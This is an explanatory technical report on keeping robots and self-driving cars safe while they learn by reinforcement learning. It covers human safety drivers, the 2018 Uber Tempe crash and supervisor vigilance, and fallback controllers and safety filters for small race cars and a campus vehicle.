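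Much the same team tried ending supervision early. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy under human supervision for 50,000 simulated steps, which took about an hour. They then trained a copy of it for another 950,000 steps with an ordinary driving reward. At each step, the copy drove only if a critic's estimates gave enough confidence that it would do better than the original policy. Otherwise the original drove. The success rate rose from 83 to 91 per cent with no further human time. The simulated car had about 36 collisions during the supervised hour and another 140 afterwards, which is fewer per step but far too many for a real car. Like the Road Runner blocker, the program that replaced the supervisor saved human time but let some failures through.

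### Mobile robots trained in a quarter of an hour

Small, slow robots have the shortest training times on hardware. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch. Their method uses the same values of +1 and −1 as H-DSAC, because both extend an earlier method from Zhou's group. It also trains the policy to imitate the person's actions directly.

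The delivery robot learned from colour and depth images to travel along a corridor 2.5 metres wide while avoiding obstacles and people. Both robots learned to follow a person across an empty car park at a distance of about four metres. Each run lasted 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or just under seven minutes of supervision. With pauses for hardware and computation, a run finished within 15 minutes. Someone also had to walk in front of the robots and stop suddenly, so that time does not cover all the human work.

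The team tested each skill 20 times. In the corridor, the delivery robot succeeded in every trial of driving straight and of stopping for a person who appeared suddenly. It avoided people who were moving in 18 of 20 trials and stationary obstacles in 17. In the car park, it succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on how the person moved. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial there.

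For comparison, the team trained a policy only by imitating about 2,000 steps of human driving. It drove straight down the corridor in only 5 of 20 trials and often got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. On the four-legged robot, it failed every time the person turned sharply, a movement that was not in either policy's training data. A person who intervenes shows the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. A competent driver's demonstrations lack these recoveries because the driver would never make those mistakes.

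Twenty trials are too few to establish that a robot is safe, because even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Seven minutes of supervision produced useful behaviour, but finding the remaining failures would take many more hours of watching.

Peng and colleagues also report simulated driving tests of the same method in which no human took part. A policy trained for 20 million steps acted as the supervisor and took over whenever it assigned the learner's action a low probability. These tests measure how efficiently the learner uses corrections, but not human effort.

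### Hours spent watching and hours spent driving

Papers on learning from interventions usually report the number of steps in which the person drove, but the person works for longer than that. In the H-DSAC simulations, the supervisor drove for 30 per cent of the steps and had to watch during the rest. The table therefore counts all the time a person spent supervising.

| Training run | Where | Human supervision | Performance afterwards |
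|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC ground vehicle | Real campus roads | 2 h 13 min, to step 80,000 | Completed the route without help |
| Peng and colleagues' two robots | Real corridor and car park | About 7 min per run | 80 to 100% of trials |
| H-DSAC | Simulator | About 1 h | 83% of new routes |
| Cai and colleagues | Simulator | 12 min | 76% of new routes |

The last row comes from *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), which tried to make watching easier. The display shows where the car will be over the next second, so the supervisor doesn't have to work it out. The method also assumes that the supervisor's correction would remain right for the next few predicted positions, and it trains the policy on those as well. The supervisor drove for 2,900 of the 10,000 steps, compared with 4,900 under the group's earlier method, and the policy succeeded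 more often. Cai and colleagues have yet to test the method on a real robot.

All of these methods cut supervision from hours to minutes by getting more out of each takeover, but they depend on the takeover being right. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. A method that labels every human action +1 and every overridden action −1 would have mislabelled many of these corrections. People may be better at driving on a campus than at controlling a robot remotely, but neither vehicle study measured how often its supervisor was right.

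Making better use of takeovers also doesn't free the supervisor from watching. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), current systems generally still rely on the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to step in. One alternative is for the robot to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that a common trigger, the policy's own uncertainty, poorly matched the moments when a human supervisor would intervene, and it trains a trigger to imitate those moments instead. Saunders and colleagues had already set the standard that any such trigger must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, because a supervisor who is waiting to be asked is no longer watching.

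The safety of supervised training depends heavily on the supervisor's attention. In the confidence-guided work, Li and colleagues give an upper bound on the accumulated probability of failure during such training. If the supervisor's own driving is always safe, the bound reduces to κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the probability that the supervisor fails to stop an unsafe action. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 10 per cent if the supervisor misses one unsafe action in 1,000, but rises to 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing, if the supervisor misses one in 100.

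## When a safety driver stops watching: the 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The car was running a fixed version of its software on a route Uber had mapped in advance and was not doing reinforcement learning, so the crash is evidence about human supervision rather than learning by trial and error.

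The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records and a camera that faced the safety driver.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

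| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has detected nothing yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 m ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
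| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
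| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system tracked Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it predicted a collision. It predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

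### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they made the system wait one second before acting if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or too abrupt a change in deceleration. During that second the system checked the hazard again, and the safety driver was supposed to take over, though no alert told her to. The system would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

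Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving, because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, its Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

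Uber had thus made the safety driver the main protection in an emergency. An attentive driver would probably have been enough. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 m from the place where it hit Herzberg. At 20 m/s, and with the 9 m/s² of braking that police measured on that road, its stopping distance was

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 9) ≈ 22 m

That leaves the driver 52 m, or about 2.6 seconds at full speed, to notice her and brake. The NTSB gives a range of 2 to 4 seconds, depending on when the driver first saw her. When the driver looked up, the car was about 18 m from her, so even instant braking could only have softened the impact.

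### What the driver was doing and what Uber knew

The safety driver's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

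Uber banned phones in its test vehicles and had a camera pointing at every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban in under a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

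Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put a second person in each car to record unusual events. It then gave that job to the driver as well, adding a tablet to simplify the recording. This allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

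The crash is weak evidence that a conscientious person's attention fades against her will, because the driver's behavior was arguably misconduct rather than complacency. She put her phone in place before the trip began, and the NTSB describes her 26.5-second glance as deliberate. But the misconduct was possible only because the car drove well enough to need no help, and it had needed none for the 19 minutes before the crash. Nobody could steer by hand along that road while looking down for 26.5 seconds. The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

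### Why attention falls when failures are rare

Psychologists distinguish two ways a supervisor's attention can decline. The first is fatigue from a long watch. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* summarises Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, in which people watching a simulated radar display became, within 30 minutes, markedly worse at detecting signals. The second is disengagement during a long wait for something to do, which can happen even to a rested person.

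Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, separated the effect of long waits between events from the effect of time on the task. Twelve people supervised a simulated aircraft autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change it made was correct. The gaps between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and people responded more slowly after longer gaps. The fitted slope implies that responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest gaps than after the shortest, during which the Tempe car would have travelled about 5 m. Responses did not slow as the session went on, though a break in the middle may have refreshed people. They did blink more often and for longer.

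Accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent whatever the gap, but Ficarella and colleagues left out the roughly one in ten trials in which participants gave no answer. Those trials are the closest parallel to Tempe, where the driver failed to see the hazard rather than responding to it slowly.

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found a similar pattern among test drivers on real roads when they analysed reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California in 2014 and 2015. After an alert, drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took over in 0.83 seconds on average. Reaction times rose with miles driven, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust in the technology. Their figures cover only the time from the alert to the takeover. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so the driver would have had to notice the danger unaided.

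A driver who looks up also needs time to understand the scene. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, a study of takeovers in partly automated cars, describes this as rebuilding awareness of the situation, and notes that drivers start with poorer awareness when they have been doing something else. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better awareness were quicker to look back at the road and switch modes after a takeover request, but awareness did little to help explain how long the full takeover took. A camera can therefore confirm that a driver's eyes are on the road without showing that the driver is ready to act.

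Peter Hancock, a critic of vigilance research, argues that the decline in vigilance is largely a product of artificial laboratory tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, replies that studies of automated driving have repeatedly found drivers getting worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. The reply makes a convincing case that the decline exists, but it doesn't establish how large it is for a trained test driver who knows the car is experimental.

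Trained drivers do prevent accidents. Google reported that its drivers took over for safety 69 times during about 424,000 miles of autonomous driving. When the company simulated what would have happened without those takeovers, 13 of the 69 ended in a collision, or about one for every 33,000 miles. Safety drivers are therefore useful, but the Tempe crash shows that a company can't assume they are watching.

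### What follows for a robot that is still learning

Neither the Tempe car nor the simulated autopilot was learning, so applying these findings to RL is an inference. Early in training, failures keep the safety driver busy. The driver of Wayve's 2018 car, for instance, had to deal with one every few seconds. Late in training, failures are rare, so the driver has less to do and more reason to trust the policy, and supervision may be at its weakest.

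Suppose that the policy fails f times an hour and the driver misses a fraction m of those failures. The number that get through is

f × m per hour

Suppose training cuts the policy's failures, f, from 20 to 2 an hour, while the share that the safety driver misses, m, rises from 1 to 10 per cent. Then 0.2 failures an hour get through both before and after. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how m changes as a robot learns. f may well fall faster than m rises, so late training need not be more dangerous overall. But counting only the policy's failures would overstate how much safer training has become. Li and colleagues' bound for supervised training has the same weakness if the probability of a missed intervention is measured early and then treated as constant.

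The gaps can become far longer than any that Ficarella and colleagues tested. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Waymo's cars in California in 2019 averaged 13,182 miles between disengagements (handovers to the human driver), or 527 hours at an average of 25 mph. A policy that is still learning can also get worse from one update to the next, as the Pong player did when it forgot about catastrophes, so a driver's experience of last week's policy may be a poor guide to today's.

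### How far precautions reduce the risk

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a lower top speed, shorter shifts, a second person in the car and a camera that checked the driver's attention. The NTSB judged that the second person and the camera began to address the oversight failures, but reported no measurements of their effect on accidents or reaction times.

The case for low speed is that a slower car needs less distance to stop. The table below applies the 0.83-second reaction time and the braking measured in Tempe to three speeds. Wayve's small Renault may have braked less sharply.

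| Speed | Distance to react and stop | Distance covered in a 5-second glance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph, Uber's limit before the crash | 39 m | 101 m |
| 25 mph, Uber's limit afterwards | 16 m | 56 m |
| 10 km/h, Wayve's 2018 limit | 2.7 m | 14 m |

Lower speeds make collisions less violent and give an attentive driver more time to react, but they don't make drivers more attentive. Even at 10 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres while its driver looks away for five seconds, which can be several times the distance it needs to leave its lane.

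Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four, with a break after two. Mackworth's result supports shorter watches, but suggests that two hours is still too long. The Tempe driver had been driving for about 45 minutes, so the new limit would not have affected her. In the autopilot experiment, responses slowed with long gaps between interventions but not with time on the task, and shorter shifts do not reduce those gaps.

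A second person in the car can notice hazards the driver misses and makes it harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed. Pennsylvania's voluntary guidance calls for a second person, or extra training for a lone driver, in tests above 25 mph. But the second person watches the same reliable system and may also become complacent, and adding them doubles the human time required.

Attention monitoring addresses the Tempe driver's inattention most directly. Uber's new camera sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. If a chime had sounded three seconds into the driver's last glance away, she would have had about 1.7 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The 26.5-second glance would probably have triggered a report more than 20 minutes before the crash. It is harder to detect that a driver's mind has wandered than that she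 has looked away. When Ficarella and colleagues tried to predict from eye movements whether a person was about to respond slowly or quickly, their best accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The strongest evidence is for automatic braking, which works whether or not the driver is watching. Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and it removed the one-second suppression of its own system's braking. It reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

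## Small race cars protected by a fallback controller

Automatic emergency braking can only stop a car. A car that is learning to steer may choose a dangerous action every few seconds, and it would get little practice if it stopped each time. A fallback controller can keep the car moving by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, which Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) call action replacement in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. For the controller to do a safety driver's job, an engineer has to supply a test for danger and a safe action to use instead.

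### Computing where a crash is still avoidable

Checking only whether the car is on the track detects danger too late to prevent a crash. At 2 m/s, a car that is 20 cm from a wall and pointing straight at it will hit it a tenth of a second later, whichever way it steers. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) therefore computed the viability kernel of their track, the set of states from which the car can avoid the boundaries indefinitely. They used a tenth-scale F1Tenth car driving at a constant speed, so a state consisted of the car's position and heading.

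They divided the track into squares of 2.5 cm, the possible headings into 41 segments and the steering range into nine angles. The computation then runs as follows:

1. Mark every state on the track as safe.
2. For each state still marked safe, use a model of the car to predict where each steering angle would take it. If no angle leads to a state that is still marked safe, remove the mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until a whole pass removes nothing.

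If Kⁱ is the set of states still marked safe after i passes, each pass computes

Kⁱ⁺¹ = {states in Kⁱ from which at least one steering angle leads back into Kⁱ}

The first pass removes the states in which every steering angle takes the car off the track at the next step. The second pass removes the states from which the car can only reach those already removed, and so on. The unsafe region grows inwards from the track boundaries. Its shape depends on the car's heading, because a car travelling parallel to a wall can safely be much closer to it than one pointing at it.

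Each square metre of track contains 40 × 40 × 41 = 65,600 states, so the first pass needs about 590,000 predictions per square metre. The computer does this work before training begins, and the car then only has to look up its state in a list. Evans and colleagues preferred this to an earlier method because they considered predicting a car's possible future states while it drove too demanding for a small onboard computer.

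### How the supervisor checks each action

Ten times a second, the policy proposed a steering angle based on 20 lidar distance readings. A program that Evans and colleagues call the supervisor predicted the car's state one step later and looked it up in the kernel. If that state was safe, the car carried out the proposed action. Otherwise a pure-pursuit controller, a simple path follower, steered the car along an arc towards a point some way ahead on the centre line of the track. This moved the car away from the boundaries.

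Evans and colleagues say that the supervisor guarantees crash-free training, but their method does not quite prove this. The kernel establishes that at least one of the nine steering angles keeps the car safe, but pure pursuit may choose a different one. Jin and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires every action of the fallback controller to lead to a safe state under every outcome that a conservative model of the system allows. The F1Tenth supervisor predicted a single outcome, using a model that reset tyre slip to zero at each step. On a reasonably wide track at 2 m/s, these gaps may rarely matter.

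An intervention also supplied the learning signal. It ended the episode and gave the policy a penalty of −1, which was the only reward in the system. If the next intervention comes n steps ahead, the discounted return is

G = −γⁿ⁻¹

This is closer to zero the longer the intervention can be postponed, so the policy learns to drive without needing help. The Twizy's algorithm learned similarly from its safety driver's takeovers, but someone had to put that car back in its lane each time. The F1Tenth car kept moving, and the next episode began wherever the fallback controller had left it.

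### Two laps of training

The car started with a randomly initialised network and trained for two laps, or about 800 steps, without crashing. At ten steps a second, this is 80 seconds of driving. Training took about ten minutes in total because the car stopped after every 20 steps to update its policy, for about 13 seconds on average. The car swerved from side to side on its first lap, but after 400 steps it needed far fewer interventions.

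Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. They tested both on the real car:

| Measure | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per lap, training track | 65.7 m | 61.6 m |
| Lap time, training track | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Average steering angle, training track | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad |
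| Distance per lap, unfamiliar track | 18.8 m | 17.3 m |

The policy trained on the car swerved less and so drove a shorter distance. Evans and colleagues conclude that training on hardware bypasses the sim-to-real gap. But much of the difference also appeared in simulation, where the two policies drove 59.8 m and 65.0 m per lap. The simulation-trained policy had also been rewarded differently, for progress and completed laps, and had crashed and restarted throughout training. The supervisor and its simple penalty may therefore explain more of the improvement than training on the real track does.

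Simulated tests on four larger tracks support this interpretation. Policies trained with the supervisor needed 6,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for ordinary training, and completed more laps. When tested without the supervisor on a scaled copy of the Monaco circuit, they finished 95 per cent of their laps, against 70 per cent for ordinary training. They crashed on the other 5 per cent, even though they had trained without crashing.

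The main limitation was the constant speed of 2 m/s, at which a 3 kg car has only 6 joules of kinetic energy. If the policy also controlled speed, the kernel would need another dimension, and allowing ten speeds would multiply the number of states by ten. The model would also have to include tyre slip, because tyres slide at racing speeds. Evans and colleagues left high-speed racing to future work.

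### A learned correction to a racing controller

Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, trained a similar car without a speed limit. Their policy never drives alone. A conventional baseline controller follows a racing line, and the policy adds a correction to its commands:

- To the steering angle, it can add up to 0.15 rad (about 9 degrees) in either direction.
- To the speed, it can add up to 2 m/s or subtract up to 0.5 m/s.

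This design, called residual learning, starts an untrained network with a competent baseline controller and limits how far the network can change that controller's commands. A correction within the limit can still be unsafe. If the baseline takes a corner at 4 m/s and the policy adds 2 m/s, the tyres need 2.25 times as much sideways grip to hold the same line.

The fallback takes over when the centre of the rear axle crosses a virtual boundary or when the car's heading differs too much from the direction of the racing line. The boundary leaves a run-off area before any physical barrier. The system then switches off the learned correction and gives the policy a penalty, and the baseline controller steers the car back to the line. A new episode begins once the heading matches again, so nobody has to carry the car back or restart it.

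The limit on heading ranges from 30 to 90 degrees. It loosens by about 3 degrees after each clean lap and tightens by the same amount after each boundary violation, so moving from the tightest setting to the loosest takes 21 more clean laps than violations. The policy must therefore stay close to the racing line at first and can deviate more as it improves.

The algorithm also spreads part of each penalty over the ten preceding steps, which cover one second of driving, because the mistake that sends a car off the track usually happens before the car leaves it. In simulation, spreading the penalty did not clearly improve average lap times, but it made results more consistent between runs.

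### Results at racing speed

This car could learn while driving, unlike the one used by Evans and colleagues, which had to stop. Its onboard processor ran one process that drove the car and another that updated the policy 32 times a second. Training lasted one battery charge, or 20 to 33 minutes.

The fastest baseline was Model and Acceleration-Based Pursuit (MAP), a version of pure pursuit that accounts for tyre behaviour. Hildisch and colleagues trained three policies for each combination of track and tyres, then let each policy drive until it completed 20 clean laps.

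| Track and tyres | Best lap, MAP alone | Best lap, with correction | Average lap, MAP alone | Average lap, with correction | Violations with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-track, high grip | 10.41 s | 9.26 s | 10.50 s | 9.56 s | 2 |
| C-track, low grip | 12.93 s | 12.23 s | 13.45 s | 12.50 s | 1 |
| Y-track, high grip | 8.55 s | 7.57 s | 8.62 s | 7.97 s | 6 |

On the Y-track, the best single lap improved by 11.5 per cent, the paper's headline figure, and the average lap improved by 7.5 per cent. The car exceeded 6.5 m/s. At that speed, a 3 kg car has about 63 joules of kinetic energy, roughly ten times as much as at 2 m/s.

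The trained policies gained some of their extra speed by sacrificing reliability. MAP alone completed its 20 laps without a violation in all three settings. The trained policies completed 180 clean laps but left the track nine times, mostly by slightly clipping a corner. One policy accounted for five of the nine.

The team also trained a policy with no baseline command to correct. Its speed was capped at 1 m/s at first, and the cap rose by 0.5 m/s after every three consecutive clean laps. After 29 minutes its best lap of 12.04 seconds was still slower than MAP's. After 82 minutes and three battery charges it reached 9.65 seconds, which was faster than MAP but slower than the residual policy that had trained for 20 minutes on the same track. Building on an existing controller cut the number of battery charges to a third, but it required a fast controller that other engineers had already built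 and tuned.

### Why the heading filter is not a guarantee

The heading filter is a rule of thumb. It doesn't predict where the car will go, and it ignores both speed and distance from the edge. At 6.5 m/s and a heading error just under 30 degrees, the car moves sideways at

6.5 × sin 30° ≈ 3.25 m/s

That is about 33 cm between policy decisions. Even the filter's strictest setting would allow this next to the boundary, yet it would stop a slow car with a slightly larger error in the middle of the track. The limit also tightens only after a violation.

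The rule worked because the car could recover from a violation in this setup. It entered the run-off area, and the baseline controller brought it back. The same filter would offer much less protection on a street lined with parked cars. Hildisch and colleagues counted the real car's violations only after training, so it is unknown how often it left the track during training. In simulation, policies without a baseline still left the track about twice in the last three minutes of a 40-minute run. The team suggests using a model-based filter to reduce violations during training.

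But Jin and colleagues note that if the filter intervenes only at the last moment, the car can oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck without reaching its goal. They propose looking several steps ahead and choosing a safe action that also serves the task. So far they have tested this only in gridworlds, which are simple simulated mazes.

### A guarantee in the form of a budget

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method with a proof of safety. Its fallback is a cautious policy, called the prior policy, which is trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data. A cost function, separate from the reward, measures harm, and the designer sets a budget d for the total cost of an episode.

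At each step t, the learning policy may act only if

cost so far + γᵗ × (pessimistic estimate of the cost to come) < d

The estimate assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and that the prior policy drives from then on, so the check leaves enough of the budget for the prior policy to finish the episode.

The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for uncertainty. Several neural networks predict how the robot will move, and the amount by which their predictions differ indicates how little data they have about an action. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted future cost is 3, ignoring discounting. If the uncertainty penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the action goes ahead. If the penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over.

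When SOOPER plans inside its learned model, it adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, whereas the check on the real robot penalises uncertainty. The policy therefore favours informative actions, but the check allows only those that fit within the budget. As data accumulates, the networks disagree less, so the uncertainty penalty falls and the check allows more. Planned runs end wherever the prior policy would take over, and they receive a cautious estimate of the reward it would go on to earn. This rewards the learner for avoiding a takeover whenever it can safely do better.

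Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof needs several conditions:

- The robot's behaviour changes smoothly with its state and action, and the designer knows limits on how fast it changes and how complex it is.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve of fixed width.
- The prior policy already keeps within the budget.
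- The true behaviour lies within the learned model's stated range of uncertainty.

They also prove that the policy's average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks as training continues, if the robot's behaviour is simple enough to learn from limited data.

Crashes can still occur when the expected cost is within budget. If each crash has a cost of 10 and the budget is 1, then, ignoring discounting, one episode in ten may end in a crash. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophe as an outcome that is unacceptable under any circumstances, so ruling out catastrophes requires a stricter limit. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees about particular states and learning from one continuous run without resets as open problems.

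### SOOPER on a real car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. Each contact with a tyre incurred a penalty equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment. The car also received a penalty of 1 for each step it spent outside the arena.

The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward while the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. This is encouraging, but Wendl and colleagues report costs rather than collisions, and a car could make light contact without exceeding the budget. The test also used an ensemble of neural networks, and nobody has proved that such ensembles meet the theorem's condition about uncertainty. The test shows that the design can work when the theorem's conditions are only approximately true.

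In a second version, the prior policy learned from about ten minutes of driving recorded on the real car, and costs again stayed within the budget. This version still needed a simulator, because a policy trained in simulation had driven the car to collect the recordings.

The quality of the fallback affects learning as well as safety. In a simulated navigation task, a hand-written fallback that only braked kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with a trained prior policy. In another simulated comparison, the team let planned runs continue past the point where the prior policy took over. That version kept incurring high costs because it received no signal that the prior policy had stepped in.

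### Why a protected learner can misjudge its actions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this last problem more closely in *Beyond Safe Execution*. Suppose a policy proposes steering into an obstacle, a filter steers the vehicle around it instead, and the vehicle earns a reward for getting past. If the algorithm credits that reward to the proposed action, the critic learns that steering into obstacles leads to reward.

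Crediting the action that the vehicle actually carried out removes this error but leaves another. The filter never allows the dangerous action, so the critic has to estimate its value without data on the result. Because the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates, it tends to favour those whose values are overestimated. It may then keep proposing dangerous actions while the filter keeps correcting them. Recovery policies for walking robots can bias learning in a related way.

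Evans and colleagues avoided the problem by ending the episode with a penalty at each intervention, which gave the proposed action a bad result of its own. Li and colleagues instead store both the proposed and the executed action and use them in four ways:

- The critic learns the results of executed actions only.
- Training lowers the critic's estimates for the policy's own choices where they exceed the return that the vehicle recorded from the same situation.
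- After a correction, the policy learns to imitate the corrected action.
- Another network predicts how often the filter will have to step in later, and the policy learns to keep that number low.

The predicted quantity is

P = (1 − γ)(i₀ + γi₁ + γ²i₂ + …)

where each i is 1 if the filter corrects the action at that step and 0 if it does not. P is 0 for a policy that never needs help and 1 for a policy that always does. It lets the policy learn that entering a bend too fast is a mistake even if the correction comes several steps later. The last two influences fade as P falls, because the filter's choices are safe but not necessarily the best ones.

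In simulated driving, one policy trained behind a safety filter became worse at driving without it. All the policies began by imitating a conventional controller, and at that point the filter corrected 3.3 per cent of their actions. Li and colleagues then trained a baseline version, Flow-Q-only, for a million steps behind the filter. By the end, the filter corrected 37 per cent of its actions, and its success rate without the filter had fallen from 70 to 42 per cent. The full method reduced corrections to 0.7 per cent and succeeded in every test without the filter.

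### The ground-vehicle trial

Largely the same team had earlier trained a campus vehicle under a human supervisor. For the race cars, a program supervised the training, after a person had driven 24 demonstrations. The policy chose a nearby point to drive towards, and a model predictive controller, which plans several moves ahead and carries out the first, calculated the steering and speed.

The filter used a barrier function h, a number that is positive when the vehicle is safe, such as its clearance from an obstacle beyond a required margin. The plan had to satisfy

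h (next step) ≥ ρ × h (now)

with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9 and the vehicle has 1 m of spare clearance, it must keep at least 0.9 m at the next step. It can therefore approach an obstacle only more and more slowly.

Li and colleagues prove that h is never negative when the filter checks it, provided the controller always finds a valid plan and the vehicle moves as the model predicts. If the model can be wrong by up to ε per step, the bound weakens over time towards −ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.9, an error of 1 cm per step could use up 10 cm of the required margin.

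The team trained the vehicle on two obstacle courses and then tested it on a third, a right-angled bend with two obstacles. The learned policies drove without the filter but still used the predictive controller. Each percentage below comes from 20 trials.

| Driver | Blocked route | Figure of eight | Unfamiliar bend | Actions corrected on the blocked route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller with safety filter | 100% | 95% | 85% | not applicable |
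| Policy after demonstrations only | 85% | 65% | 55% | 4.31% |
| Policy after protected training | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0.68% |

The team measured the correction rates in separate runs with the filter on. The trained policy completed the figure of eight in 15.4 seconds, compared with 16.7 seconds for the conventional controller, and kept slightly more clearance.

The improvement over the demonstrations is convincing, but the policy's lead over the conventional controller on the unfamiliar bend, 19 successes against 17, could easily be chance. More important for safety, the conventional controller failed three times on that bend despite using the same kind of barrier filter, and in at least one of those failures it touched the second obstacle. A filter that has been proven to work can still fail when the proof's conditions do not hold on the real vehicle. The vehicle results do not include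 a count of collisions during training.

### The cost of maps, localisation and models

With a fallback controller, a person doesn't have to watch for danger, but the controller needs information that a person would get by looking. To check whether an action would take the car off the track, it needs the positions of the track edge and the car, and a way to predict how the car will move.

| Study | Prepared before training | How the car located itself |
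|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Track map, centre line, car model, viability kernel | Lidar readings matched to the map |
| Hildisch and colleagues | Track map, racing line, tuned baseline controller | Lidar and motion sensors, matched to the map |
| Wendl and colleagues | Simulator, prior policy, cost function | Motion-capture system |
| Li and colleagues | Vehicle model, barrier functions, 24 human demonstrations | Integrated navigation system, with lidar, cameras and radar for the surroundings |

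An error in any of these can make the protection fail. If the F1Tenth car's position estimate is wrong by 10 cm, the supervisor looks up a state four squares away from the true one and may approve an action that leads off the track. A motion-capture system gives precise positions, but the car can then train only where the cameras are installed.

Evans and colleagues needed the map only for training. Their finished policy steered from lidar readings alone and completed laps on a second track without the supervisor. Training under supervision on that track would have required a new map and a new kernel. The policies that Hildisch and colleagues trained still needed the map and the baseline controller after training, and adapted poorly to new tracks. When the team moved three of them from the C-track to the Y-track without further training, the policies left the track 22 times in total, and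 two drove so unreliably that the team ended their runs early. After about 20 more minutes of training each, the total fell to four.

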